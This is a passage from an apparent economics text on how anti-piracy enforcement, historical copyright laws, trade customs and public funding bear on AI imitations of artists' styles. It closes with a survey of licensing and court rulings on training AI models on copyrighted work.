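The Chinese shoe industry shows what happens when ordinary enforcement drops. According to Qian, after the cut in monitoring described earlier, recorded fakes rose from zero at the typical brand to an average of about 857,000 pairs a year, and the number of new counterfeiters peaked as early as 1996.

Footwear's share of the quality agency's resources fell by 82 percent, but we can't calculate an elasticity because the number of fakes rose from zero, which makes the percentage increase undefined. Brands also set up their own offices to look for fakes after the cut, so some of the increase may reflect better detection. On the other hand, a representative of one brand told Qian that the company didn't try to track down fakes that didn't threaten it, so some may have gone uncounted. The rise is still convincing evidence that monitoring had kept fakes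 out, because brands with poor connections at the agency suffered most.

A brand may not want to eliminate every fake. In an interview for *Counterfeiting* (Mahajan 2013), Qian advised brands to concentrate on fakes that are close substitutes for their products, since inferior ones can act as advertising. Microsoft went further in China, where it began strict enforcement only once most users depended on its products. Bill Gates said that if people were going to steal software, "we want them to steal ours". A novelist has less reason to tolerate imitations, because reading one doesn't commit anyone to buying the novelist's books later.

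### What anti-piracy measures achieved

Digital piracy is a closer comparison for AI than shoes are, because a pirated file also costs almost nothing to supply.

| Measure | Quantity measured | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| French warning law, 2009 | iTunes music sales | +22 to 25% | About two years |
| Swedish disclosure of file-sharers' risk through a new law, 2009 | Music sales | +36% | Six months, then almost nothing |
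| Closure of kino.to, 2011 | Its users' visits to pirate sites | −27% | About six months |
| Closure of Megaupload, 2012 | Studios' digital film revenue | +6.5 to 8.5% | 18 weeks |
| British block of one site, 2012 | Visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Three months |
| British blocks of 19 and 53 sites, 2013 and 2014 | Visits to paid streaming sites | +7 to 12% | Three months each |

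Under France's HADOPI law, people who shared files illegally would get two warnings. After a third offence within a year, a judge could suspend their internet access for up to a month. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared iTunes sales in France with sales in five other European countries. French sales rose relative to sales in the other countries in spring 2009, when the debate in parliament was in the news. The first warnings went out more than a year later, and no one had been penalised by the time the data ended in May 2011.

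Sales rose by about 30 percent in genres with a lot of piracy and 7 percent in genres with little. This is the pattern one would expect if the law caused the increase, although neither figure is statistically reliable on its own. Downloads made up about a fifth of French music sales in 2011, so the industry's total gain was much smaller than 22 percent unless CD sales also rose. The record industry's international federation paid one of the researchers to present the results.

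A Swedish law that took effect in April 2009 made it easier to catch file-sharers. Adermon and Liang's *Piracy and music sales* (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16 percent while music sales rose by 36 percent. Both effects had almost disappeared after six months, which the paper attributes to weak enforcement. An earlier version, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

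Both laws seem to have worked mainly by frightening people, and fear fades if people don't see anyone getting caught. Someone who believes file-sharing carries a 10 percent risk of a $500 fine faces an expected cost of $50. If months pass without anyone they know getting caught, they may lower their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, which reduces the expected cost to 50 cents. In France the gap in sales may also have narrowed towards the end, but the data are too noisy to tell.

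### Why closing one site often failed

When the American government closed Megaupload in January 2012, it seized servers holding about 25 million gigabytes of data, much of it pirated. Many other sites that linked to those files stopped working too, and some competitors restricted sharing within days. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) found that digital film sales and rentals grew faster after the shutdown in countries where more people had used Megaupload.

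The 6.5 to 8.5 percent gain applied to a small part of the business, since digital platforms accounted for about 7 percent of worldwide consumer spending on films in 2012. Other research found that cinema revenue fell for films with narrow releases, probably because fewer pirates were recommending them. Danaher and Smith also point out that when a site closes, people who would never have paid for a film lose access to it and the studio gains nothing.

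The German site kino.to mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, so the files survived when police closed it in June 2011. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany and 15,000 in three other countries. Kino.to had received 79 percent of German visits to pirate streaming sites, yet after it closed, its users cut their visits to such sites by only 27 percent. Visits fell by 4.5 percent across all Germans in the sample, most of whom had never used kino.to. Legal viewing did not clearly increase.

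People who had never used kino.to but read news of its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 percent, mostly after articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Within six months, an existing rival and a new site each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, an earlier version of the paper by Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, describes this as "a high elasticity of supply". A site of links was cheap to replace, much as a deleted AI song is now.

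Some of the difference between the two closures may come from what viewers could buy instead. Germans had no subscription service like Netflix in 2011, but Netflix was well established in Brazil when police there closed the linking site MegafilmesHD in 2015. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) estimates that affected users made 20 percent more visits to rival pirate streaming sites and 6 percent more visits to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were the least likely to switch to Netflix, presumably because they could least afford it.

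### Why blocking many sites worked better

Blocking a pirate site leaves it running but stops a country's internet providers from connecting customers to it. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares three waves of blocks ordered by British courts, checking whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their habits more than light users did. After the 2012 block of The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, its users went to other pirate sites or used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. Only the later waves, which blocked 19 and then 53 sites, brought a lasting rise in legal viewing over the three months measured.

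This is likely because finding and learning to use a new site takes effort. Suppose there are 20 equally popular pirate sites and each user is familiar with three of them. If the authorities block one site, every user still knows at least two that work. If they block 19, only 15 percent of users know the one that remains, and the others must search for a replacement that might carry malware. Some will decide that a subscription is less trouble. The elasticity therefore depends on how many sites are already blocked, and blocking the nineteenth can achieve a good deal even if blocking the first achieved nothing.

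TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that blocks of pirate sites in India and Brazil between 2019 and 2021, each covering at least 173 sites, raised visits to legal services by 3.1 to 8.1 percent. In Brazil, visits to unblocked pirate sites also rose. It is unclear how long such gains last. Danaher told TorrentFreak that few companies can track the same users for long enough, and an Italian study of more than two dozen sites found that the effects wore off. The film industry's trade association gives about $1 million a year to the university centre behind the British, Indian and Brazilian research, though the researchers say they are free to publish any findings.

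*The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) concludes that website blocking in Europe carries a substantial risk of unintended harm and arguably fails to achieve its full purpose.

Publishers can instead ask websites to remove pirated copies of individual books. Reimers (2016), in *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, found that this raised e-book sales by more than 14 percent, mostly by preventing casual copying rather than professional piracy. A randomised experiment, *Internet piracy and book sales*, confirmed that removal makes pirated books harder to find, but it included too few titles to determine the effect on sales.

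### Where AI imitations could be stopped

Selling an AI imitation usually involves several companies. A developer supplies the model, a store or streaming service distributes the result, and a payment firm processes the payment. Each could refuse to take part.

Developers can raise the cost of imitation itself. Suno's download limit, for example, raised the cost per downloaded song from 1.6 to 50 cents. In the formula above, seizure would have to reach about 97 percent to have the same effect. But someone imitating a musician can switch to Google's model at 8 cents a song, just as kino.to's users switched sites. Filters have a similar weakness, since users who couldn't ask for Hayao Miyazaki's style could still ask for Studio Ghibli's.

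Stores can limit uploads. In September 2023, Amazon capped self-publishers at three new titles a day, which still permits more than a thousand books a year. Even Coral Hart published far fewer than that. New releases on Amazon later reached three times their 2022 level. The cap did not keep AI books out, though new releases might have grown faster without it.

A ban can do more if the store checks submissions. The stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied kept AI images out of searches for brand names, and output of images made without AI held up about 20 percent better there than in the markets open to AI. This is probably the best measurement of how exclusion affects human creators. It doesn't show that exclusion reduces the total number of AI images, because sellers could upload them under ordinary search terms instead.

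Deezer's limits on royalties and recommendations may help explain why AI tracks get so few plays there, but nobody knows how many they would get without the limits. People still upload AI tracks in large numbers. If a track costs 8 cents to generate and would earn $1 undetected, uploaders lose money on average only if Deezer catches more than 92 percent of such tracks.

Companies that control payments could penalize fly-by-night sellers, who usually escape punishment. Kino.to earned an estimated €150,000 a month from advertising, and without that income its owners would have had little reason to run it. A bookstore could hold royalties for three months and keep them if it catches the seller breaking its rules. A seller who is owed $2,000 and has a 10 percent chance of being caught would lose $200 on average, more than the $81 it costs to generate a novel. The store would also need to verify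 who receives the money, so that a seller with 21 pen names could lose the income from all of them at once.

### Imitations that enforcement cannot reach

Some developers release models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Once people have copies, the developer can't add a filter, limit downloads or close an account. The authorities shut down Megaupload by seizing its servers, but no single set of servers holds every copy of a downloadable model. Stores and payment firms can still refuse works made with such a model if they can recognise them.

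Most style imitation is also lawful, so governments have no legal basis for using nearly all of their measures against piracy. Courts block sites that help people infringe copyright, and the French law punished infringement, but neither measure could be used against a new novel in Cormac McCarthy's style. Imitations would also be harder to find, because a company can search for a pirated book by its title and text, while an imitation has a different title and text. Police and courts can still act against false names and royalty fraud.

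A private store can also refuse lawful works, but it needs an incentive to do so. Amazon takes a commission on AI novels as it does on others, so excluding them costs it money unless stocking them would drive readers to other stores. Small shops whose customers trust their selection have more to gain from refusing AI work, though they reach fewer buyers.

These controls don't apply when customers generate imitations for themselves. When a company uses a downloaded model to illustrate its own newsletter, the illustrator loses the commission, but the company needs no store and receives no payment that anyone could withhold.

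## What exclusive rights and trade customs achieved in earlier periods of cheap copying

Where no law forbids an imitation, originators can ask for a new law, agree not to copy one another, or find someone to pay for the work before it goes on sale. People in trades from engraving to stand-up comedy have tried these arrangements since the eighteenth century. The arrangements are meant to produce more or better originals, so one that stops copying can still fail. It may also raise prices for buyers. Few historical records measure the effects on both originals and prices.

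### Hogarth and the engravers' act

William Hogarth sold his series of prints *A Harlot's Progress* by subscription from his own shop, which guaranteed him a minimum income before he began to engrave. By April 1732 he had taken more than £1,200. According to *Commentary on the Engravers' Act (1735)* (Deazley, 2008), London's printsellers, whom Hogarth had cut out of the business, soon undercut him with eight unauthorised imitations. Hogarth and a small group of other artists then petitioned Parliament.

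The resulting Act gave the designer of a print the sole right to reproduce it for 14 years. It was the first British copyright law to cover anything other than writing. It also banned copies that added or removed a few details. Hogarth issued his next major series, *A Rake's Progress*, on June 25, 1735, the day the Act came into force. Apart from a few piracies from Dublin, unauthorised copies of his later work almost disappeared until the 1750s, when the copyrights began to expire.

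The Engravers' Copyright Act of 1735 was easy to enforce because the copiers were established dealers with shops and stock. It also required every print to carry its owner's name, so copiers could not plead ignorance. But the disappearance of copies is only weak evidence that the Act led to more original prints, since Hogarth had already made *A Harlot's Progress* without it. Buyers also lost the cheap versions.

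The engravers did not ask for a right over subjects or styles, and they accepted that anyone could engrave a subject someone else had already treated. They argued that such work would be easy to tell from a copy because each artist's design was as distinctive as handwriting. An image generator undermines that argument because it can reproduce an artist's distinctive style without copying any particular print.

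### Italian opera with and without copyright

Opera offers a much better test of whether copyright leads to new work. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, used the timing of Napoleon's victories in Italy, which had nothing to do with music. Lombardy and Venetia came under French control early and in 1801 adopted France's copyright law, which gave composers exclusive rights for life and their heirs another ten years. States that came under French rule after 1804 received the new French civil code, which kept copyright where it already existed but did not introduce it elsewhere. Until the 1820s, only two of the eight states in the study had copyright, although all eight shared a language and a musical culture.

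Giorcelli and Moser collected about 2,600 operas composed between 1770 and 1900. In *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?*, a short summary of the research, they report that after 1801 the output of new operas in Lombardy and Venetia rose by 157 percent compared with the other states. The operas also became more popular and lasted longer, as measured by whether an opera appeared in a standard reference work on notable performances, whether the Metropolitan Opera in New York ever staged it, and whether Amazon still sold it in the 2010s.

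Copyright let composers charge theatres for every performance, which gave them a financial reason to write works worth reviving. Without it, a theatre paid only once, when the composer delivered the score. Gioacchino Rossini, who thought the theatres in Naples paid too little, announced that he would give them pieces with "nothing new in them but the variations".

Some of the 157 percent increase may reflect composers who moved. An opera written for Milan instead of Naples adds one to the count in a state with copyright and subtracts one in a state without it, but Italy's total stays the same. Milan also became the capital of Napoleon's Italian kingdom, which may have brought its theatres more money. However, new operas also increased when the remaining states adopted copyright between 1826 and 1840, which Milan's new status can't explain.

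Longer copyright achieved much less. Giorcelli and Moser found no benefit from extending it beyond the composer's life, and output fell after some extensions. Few operas stayed on stage long enough to earn anything in the added years. The original law already gave a composer of average age about 39 years of protection. Even for an opera that earned the same amount every year, another 20 years would add only about 2 percent to its value at the 10 percent discount rate used earlier, too little to have much effect on a composer's decision to write it.

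### What longer copyright cost British readers

Longer copyright keeps books expensive for readers. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, measured this effect using an incidental change in British law. Parliament passed the Copyright Act of 1814 to clarify which libraries should receive free copies of new books. Li and colleagues explain that a member of Parliament who was also an author used the legislation to lengthen copyright.

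| | Copyright before 1814 | Copyright after 1814 |
|---|---|---|
| Author died within 14 years of publication | 14 years | 28 years |
| Author lived longer than that | 28 years | 28 years, or the author's life if longer |

Authors were 46 on average when a book first came out, so few could expect to live much beyond the 28 years of copyright they already had. The Act therefore doubled the term for books by authors who had died early and left it almost unchanged for the rest. Li and colleagues compared price changes in the two groups and found that doubling the term raised prices by roughly 50 percent.

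Publishers used the extra years of copyright to charge different readers different prices over time. Suppose some readers will pay 12 shillings for a book and the rest will pay 4. The publisher can sell an expensive edition first and a cheap one years later, but only if copyright stops rivals from printing a cheap edition in the meantime, so a longer copyright lets the publisher wait longer.

The higher prices could not encourage dead authors to write, but they might have led to new books if publishers passed some of the expected profit on to living authors. MacGarvie and Moser (2015), in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, collected records of payments for 207 works of fiction and found that the inflation-adjusted median payment nearly doubled, from about £84 in 1800–1814 to £166 in 1815–1829. Without the novels of Walter Scott, the best-paid author of the period, the median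 rose by 59 percent.

The Act can account for only a small part of that increase. If one author in three died within 14 years of publication, a publisher who bought a copyright after 1814 could expect an extra 14 years of protection in a third of cases. At a discount rate of 10 percent and a constant yearly profit, this makes the average copyright worth about 7 percent more. Most of the rise in payments must have had other causes, such as growing demand for novels, and MacGarvie and Moser had no comparison group that could separate the Act's effect from these. The evidence that longer copyright made books more expensive is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it led to more books.

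### American publishers who respected one another's claims

The United States gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, and its first copyright act, in 1790, expressly allowed Americans to reprint foreign books. In *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, Khan examined copyright registrations, book prices, lawsuits and the accounts of a large publisher, and concluded that the country seems to have benefited from this piracy.

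But British authors kept writing because copyright at home still let them earn a living from British readers, as Spoo (2017) points out in *Courtesy Paratexts*. The American market therefore shows that one country can gain by copying another's books, but not that authors would have written them if every country had done the same. Imitating a style is lawful almost everywhere, so a novelist today has no home market protected from it.

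American publishers had their own costs to recover. A New York firm might buy advance sheets, early proofs that let it set the type before a book came out in Britain, and advertise the book. A Philadelphia firm could then reprint it within days or even hours and benefit from the first firm's advertising. From about 1850, the larger publishers dealt with this through a custom they called the courtesy of the trade.

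Under the custom, the first firm to announce a foreign book had the right to publish it. Because firms sometimes disputed who had announced first, the rule later required a firm to buy the advance sheets or reach an agreement with the author. A firm that had published and paid an author could expect first refusal of the author's next book. Firms could sell these claims to each other, although an American court ruled in 1865 that they were not legal property.

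Some authors received large sums. Harper and Brothers paid Charles Dickens £1,250 for the right to print *Great Expectations* in its magazine. But one publisher estimated in 1876 that publishers typically paid £25 to £100 for advance sheets. These figures don't settle the dispute described earlier over how many British authors were paid at all, because account books and letters are most likely to survive for famous authors.

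The publishers responded to intruders in stages, beginning with a polite letter, which was often enough. When Harper announced a book by the French critic Hippolyte Taine in 1870, the publisher Henry Holt wrote to ask whether his firm wasn't entitled to it, having published several of Taine's books, and Harper withdrew. If letters failed, the injured firm complained in the trade press and asked booksellers not to stock the rival edition. After that, it might cut its own price until the intruder's edition was unprofitable, or reprint the intruder's books in return.

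Even firms that accepted the rules could disagree about how to apply them. In 1881 Harper and Scribner's both claimed Thomas Carlyle's *Reminiscences*, one through its dealings with Carlyle and the other through his executor. Both published the book and then bought full-page notices in *Publishers' Weekly* to argue their cases.

The custom was meant to prevent competition, so it raised prices for readers to some extent. MacGarvie and Moser cite Khan's finding that the publisher Ticknor and Fields sold pirated European books for more than copyrighted American ones between 1832 and 1858. Trade courtesy may explain the higher prices, but so may the choice of books, because a publisher who could reprint anything from Europe would choose what readers wanted most.

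### Why the custom failed against newcomers

Only about ten firms are known to have followed the custom in the 1870s, and each had a list of books that the others could reprint in retaliation. Suppose an established publisher could make $1,000 by reprinting a book that another firm had claimed. If rivals responded by reprinting two of the publisher's bestsellers, it might lose $3,000, so it would do better to respect the claim. A new firm with no bestsellers would not face this risk. Its rivals could cut the price of the disputed book, but if the new firm still made a profit of $300, reprinting would be worthwhile.

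Established publishers also lost money when they punished a newcomer. When John W. Lovell reprinted the poems of Jean Ingelow in 1880, her usual publisher, Roberts Brothers, appealed to booksellers' consciences and cut the prices of its own editions by as much as half. A firm can afford to do this against one intruder but not against many. Ten years later, Lovell was himself publishing an Ingelow book labelled "Authorized Edition", so reprinters may have come to value the custom once they had authors and reputations to protect.

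The custom was breaking down in the 1870s and 1880s, as many new firms ignored it and sold cheap paper-covered reprints. Holt had been paying Thomas Hardy a 10 percent royalty, but so many firms pirated his novels that publishing them became unprofitable. Once several firms had reprinted a book, even the publishers who followed the custom considered it free for anyone to use. New antitrust laws also made agreements among publishers look suspect. In 1891, Congress gave foreign authors copyright on certain conditions. Bowdoin College links the change to Americans having begun to produce work worth protecting.

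Some reprinters escaped punishment because they were small. Thomas Bird Mosher, who began printing elegant editions in Maine in 1891, paid some foreign authors and not others. Spoo (2013), in *Without Copyrights*, explains that Mosher's business was too small and specialised to threaten or provoke the large publishers. Someone who generates a novel for $81 under a new pen name is in a similar position, but thousands of such sellers can together take a large share of a market.

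### A boycott by dress designers

American dress designers lacked legal rights against copying, so in 1932 they founded the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members agreed not to supply any shop that sold copies of their designs. According to the Supreme Court in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Guild registered designs, sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members' books and fined those who sold to a boycotted shop. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate.

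The Guild had power over shops because the shops needed its members' dresses. In 1936, members made more than 60 percent of the women's garments that sold for $10.75 or more at wholesale. A department store could give up cheap copies more easily than most of the better dresses on the market.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the boycott was illegal. It called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made and enforced its own rules for commerce. The Guild had wanted to present evidence that copying did serious harm, but the Court held that such harm would not justify the boycott, even if copying were a tort under state law. The Court therefore didn't have to determine whether the boycott had led to more or better designs, or how much more shoppers had paid because of it. Designers went on producing new clothes after the Guild lost, but this doesn't mean that copying helped them,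 as the earlier discussion of fashion cycles explained.

The ruling still limits what originators can do together. A bookshop may decide on its own to refuse AI novels. But if the largest publishers agreed to stop supplying every shop that sold AI imitations, they would be acting much as the Guild did, and an American court would probably stop them.

### Comedians and chefs

Some groups protect originals without contracts, fines or tribunals. For *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, Oliar and Sprigman (2008) interviewed stand-up comedians about joke theft. Copyright covers the wording of a joke, but a thief can easily reword it, and a lawsuit costs more than most jokes are worth. Comedians enforce their own rule, which also covers the idea behind a joke. A comedian who recognises a stolen joke usually complains to the thief in private. If that fails, other comedians may spread the story and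 refuse to appear on the same bill, and some clubs stop booking the thief.

Oliar and Sprigman also describe a change in comedians' material. In vaudeville, the variety theatre of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, comedians shared a stock of jokes and competed mainly on how they told them. As the rule against theft took hold, they put more work into writing their own, often more personal, acts. The rule probably encouraged this by giving comedians exclusive use of what they wrote, though nobody has counted new jokes before and after the change. More personal material may also have helped the rule take hold, because a story about a comedian's own family is easier to recognise as stolen than an old joke about a mother-in-law.

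*Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems* (Fauchart and von Hippel, 2008) found similar rules among accomplished French chefs, whose recipes have little legal protection. A chef should not copy a colleague's dish exactly, should not pass on a secret that a colleague has shared, and should credit a dish's creator. Chefs who break these rules lose their colleagues' respect and help with technical problems. The rules leave chefs free to develop variations. They also improve access to knowledge, because chefs share more with colleagues they trust. The study did not measure whether the rules led to more new dishes.

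Comedians and leading chefs belong to groups small enough for news of a theft to reach most of the people who matter. They deal with one another for years, so a bad reputation is damaging. They also perform or serve their work in public, where someone who knows the original is likely to notice a copy. Customers rarely punish copying, since a diner may enjoy a copied dish as much as the original and never learn who created it.

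The rules are much less effective if any of these conditions is missing. A comedian who steals a joke from a colleague in the same city risks losing future bookings, but someone who posts it online under a false name does not. Imitating a comedian's style is also harder to detect than copying a joke. An AI-written routine in a comedian's style may contain none of the comedian's jokes, so colleagues have no specific joke to recognise.

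### Paying for the work in advance

Patrons and governments can pay for an original without stopping anyone from imitating it. In the investment condition, their money covers part of the first-copy cost, so sales need to recover less. If a grant covers the whole cost, the work can go ahead even if the retained share is zero, and readers can have it free. Public money could therefore pay for the foreign reporting discussed earlier, whose facts rivals can repeat within minutes.

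Similarly, Hogarth's subscribers promised their money for *A Harlot's Progress* before the copies existed, but they had already heard of him. Beginners need patrons who will take a chance on them, or a fund that doesn't choose by reputation.

In 2022 Ireland began testing such a fund in a randomised experiment. The government chose 2,000 artists and other creative workers by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants, to be paid €325 a week for three years. It also followed about 1,000 unsuccessful applicants for comparison. The government reported that in the first six months, recipients spent 3.5 more hours a week on their art than the comparison group and were more likely to have completed new work. Because the lottery decided who was paid, differences in talent or ambition are unlikely to explain this. But the artists reported their own hours, and recipients had a reason to make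 the money look well spent.

The payment comes to €16,900 a year, and the extra 3.5 hours a week add up to about 180 hours a year. At that early rate, the government paid roughly €93 for each extra hour of creative work, so much of the money supported work that artists would have done anyway. The payment also raised low incomes, which was part of its purpose. Over three years an artist receives €50,700 before tax, which would roughly cover the $45,000 shortfall of the illustrator in the earlier example, who lost half of the routine jobs that pay for years of practice.

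Public money replaces lost sales less well where publishers also use sales to learn what readers want. A novelist on a grant can write a book that nobody reads without losing any income. Prizes partly avoid this problem by paying only for finished work that a jury admires, but the author needs another income while writing it. A jury that wants to reward human authors also has to establish who wrote the book, and the dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel showed how hard that can be.

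### Which conditions hold when anyone can imitate

| Arrangement | Effect on new originals | Cost of access | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engravers' act | Not measured | Buyers lost cheap copies | Copiers with known shops |
| First copyright for opera | Large increase | Theatres paid for each performance | Public performances |
| Longer copyright | None found for opera | Book prices up by about half | Works that sell for decades |
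| Trade courtesy | Not measured; British copyright paid authors | Less competition among publishers | A few firms with lists to lose |
| Designers' boycott | Not measured | Not measured | Control of supplies, and a tolerant law |
| Rules among comedians and chefs | More personal comedy, perhaps | Some jokes and dishes off limits | Small groups and visible copying |
| Public funding | More time and new work | Taxes | Knowing whom to pay |

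The trade customs are the least likely to work against anonymous users of AI. They worked among people who expected to meet again and could do one another some harm. A person who asks a chatbot for a story in a novelist's style has usually never met the novelist and doesn't depend on other novelists for work. A custom can still restrain professionals who know one another, such as illustrators who share clients, from imitating a colleague's style. But the colleague gains little if everyone else continues to imitate it.

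Public funding remains more effective because it doesn't require anyone to find the imitators, but funders do need a way to decide who counts as an artist. When a portfolio costs a few dollars to generate, an open lottery will attract people who have never practised the art, so funders will have to check applicants' training, earlier sales or work done in person. These checks favour established artists, although the people who most need the money are often beginners.

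Copyright has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from Italian states that began with no copyright. Today's authors and composers already have copyright that lasts far longer than Rossini's did, and extending it further would do almost nothing for them. They are losing sales to works that imitate their style, which none of these historical rights covered. A right over style might encourage more originals, or it might discourage them by making it risky to learn from earlier artists. We can't learn which from the opera results, because composers in Milan could still write in Rossini's style.

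The opera law also worked because composers could collect from theatres rather than from each member of the audience. Theatres were few, advertised their programmes and could not move away. The users of an AI system are as hard to pursue as an audience, but the company that runs it is about as easy to find as a theatre.

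## Paying originators when AI systems learn from their work

Most AI companies trained their models on other people's work without paying for it. Lawmakers could let originators refuse permission for training, or make the companies pay a set price without giving originators a veto. They have chosen the second approach several times before.

### Piano rolls, radio and blank tapes

In the early 1900s player pianos played music from rolls of perforated paper. Roll makers paid composers nothing, and in 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that they didn't have to, because nobody could read a roll as sheet music. Congress wanted composers to be paid but worried that an ordinary exclusive right might give control of the market to the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos. Aeolian had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers. The Copyright Act of 1909 therefore created a compulsory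 licence, a legal right to use a work without consent at a set price. Once a composer had let one firm record a song, any other firm could record it for 2 cents a copy.

Composers gained a new source of income, and small record companies could record any song that had already been recorded. But Congress left the price at 2 cents until 1978, by which time consumer prices had risen more than sixfold. The rate was also a ceiling, since no record company would agree to pay more than the law required. A panel of judges now sets the rate. For 2023 it was 12 cents, about a fifth of the original 2 cents after adjusting for inflation.

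Collecting societies license many works at once and share the money among their members. American composers and publishers founded ASCAP in 1914 to collect from restaurants, dance halls and later radio stations, none of which could negotiate separately for every song. A station pays one fee for everything the society represents. When ASCAP demanded much higher fees, broadcasters set up a rival society, BMI, and kept ASCAP's songs off most stations for much of 1941, until ASCAP settled for less. BMI also signed country and blues songwriters whom ASCAP had largely ignored, so the dispute also changed who got paid. Since 1950 a federal court has been able to set ASCAP's fees when the two sides can't agree.

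Home taping was harder to charge for because nobody could monitor it. West Germany responded in 1965 with a levy on recording equipment. The United States followed in 1992, adding 2 percent to the price of digital audio recorders and 3 percent to blank digital media. The money was divided in fixed shares among record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers. A levy charges people who never copy music, and it can quickly become outdated. The American levy did not cover the technology that made copying almost free. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that no levy was due on a portable MP3 player because it copied songs from a computer, which the law did not cover.

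### Who has to pay under American law

American courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission, as Williams reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unauthorised copying. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market.

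In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the AI model Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large (TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026)).

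The settlement compensates for piracy, so it sets no price for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys a $15 paperback, scans it and trains a model on it owes the author nothing more.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors objected to Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models. Chhabria found for Meta but wrote that authors with better evidence could often win, mainly because of market dilution, the harm that large numbers of AI-generated books do to sales of the originals. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces too many competing writers.

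Revenue per title has fallen in most genres of self-published fiction, which gives authors some of the evidence that Chhabria found missing. An individual author may still struggle to use it, because dilution is easier to prove for authors as a group. If Meta had left one novelist's books out of its training data, almost as many AI novels would have appeared, and that novelist would have lost almost as many sales.

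In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office also accepted dilution as a relevant harm. It concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not (EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026)). The Office recommended leaving licensing to the market for now. For kinds of work where the market fails, it suggested letting a collecting society license a whole class of works, including those of non-members who have not opted out.

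The first appeals ruling on AI training favoured the copyright owner. On September 29, 2026, a federal court in Philadelphia rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries of legal rulings from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a rival search engine (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Ross's system generated no new text, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel, as Jahner notes in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026). The court stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in cases that do (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

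The trial judge in the Ross case wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" to count as harm, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If other courts agree, a developer that trains without a licence harms the owner by not paying for one. But Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees as harm. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an owner is entitled to the fee only if the use requires permission.

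### Deals and proposals

Some companies have paid without waiting for the courts to rule. In music, Universal settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. None of the companies disclosed the amounts. Music is unusually suited to such deals because three companies control a large share of commercial recordings, while book rights are more scattered. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a three-year training licence for selected older non-fiction titles at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher.

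In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets companies analyse works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. This lets originators refuse, but doesn't entitle them to payment if they don't. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reports that the EU has also considered a statutory (compulsory) licence. The British government proposed an opt-out like the EU's in December 2024, but artists strongly opposed it and the government later dropped it as its preferred option.

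An Indian government committee came closest to the 1909 model. In December 2025 it proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, without the owner's consent, in return for a percentage of their revenue. A single body would collect the money and distribute it through collecting societies. Because the payment is a percentage, inflation would not erode it as it did the 2-cent rate. Developers would also avoid the cost of seeking permission for each work. If clearing the rights to one image took $10 of staff time, clearing a billion images would cost $10 billion before any licence fees.

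### When free training reduces the supply of new work

The economist Joshua Gans distinguishes small models, trained on works whose owners a developer can identify and pay, from large ones trained on much of the web. According to Liang and Lu's summary of his 2024 paper, copyright strengthens the incentive to create and makes society better off in the case of small models, because developers and owners can agree on a price in advance. They can't do this for large models, so copyright's effect there is ambiguous. Gans therefore suggests letting developers train first, with compensation afterwards for owners who can show harm.

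In this sense, a music generator trained on three companies' catalogues is a small model, however many songs they contain, while a general chatbot is a large one. Compensation afterwards works better for a newspaper that can count its lost visits than for a novelist, who would have to prove how many readers chose an AI novel instead.

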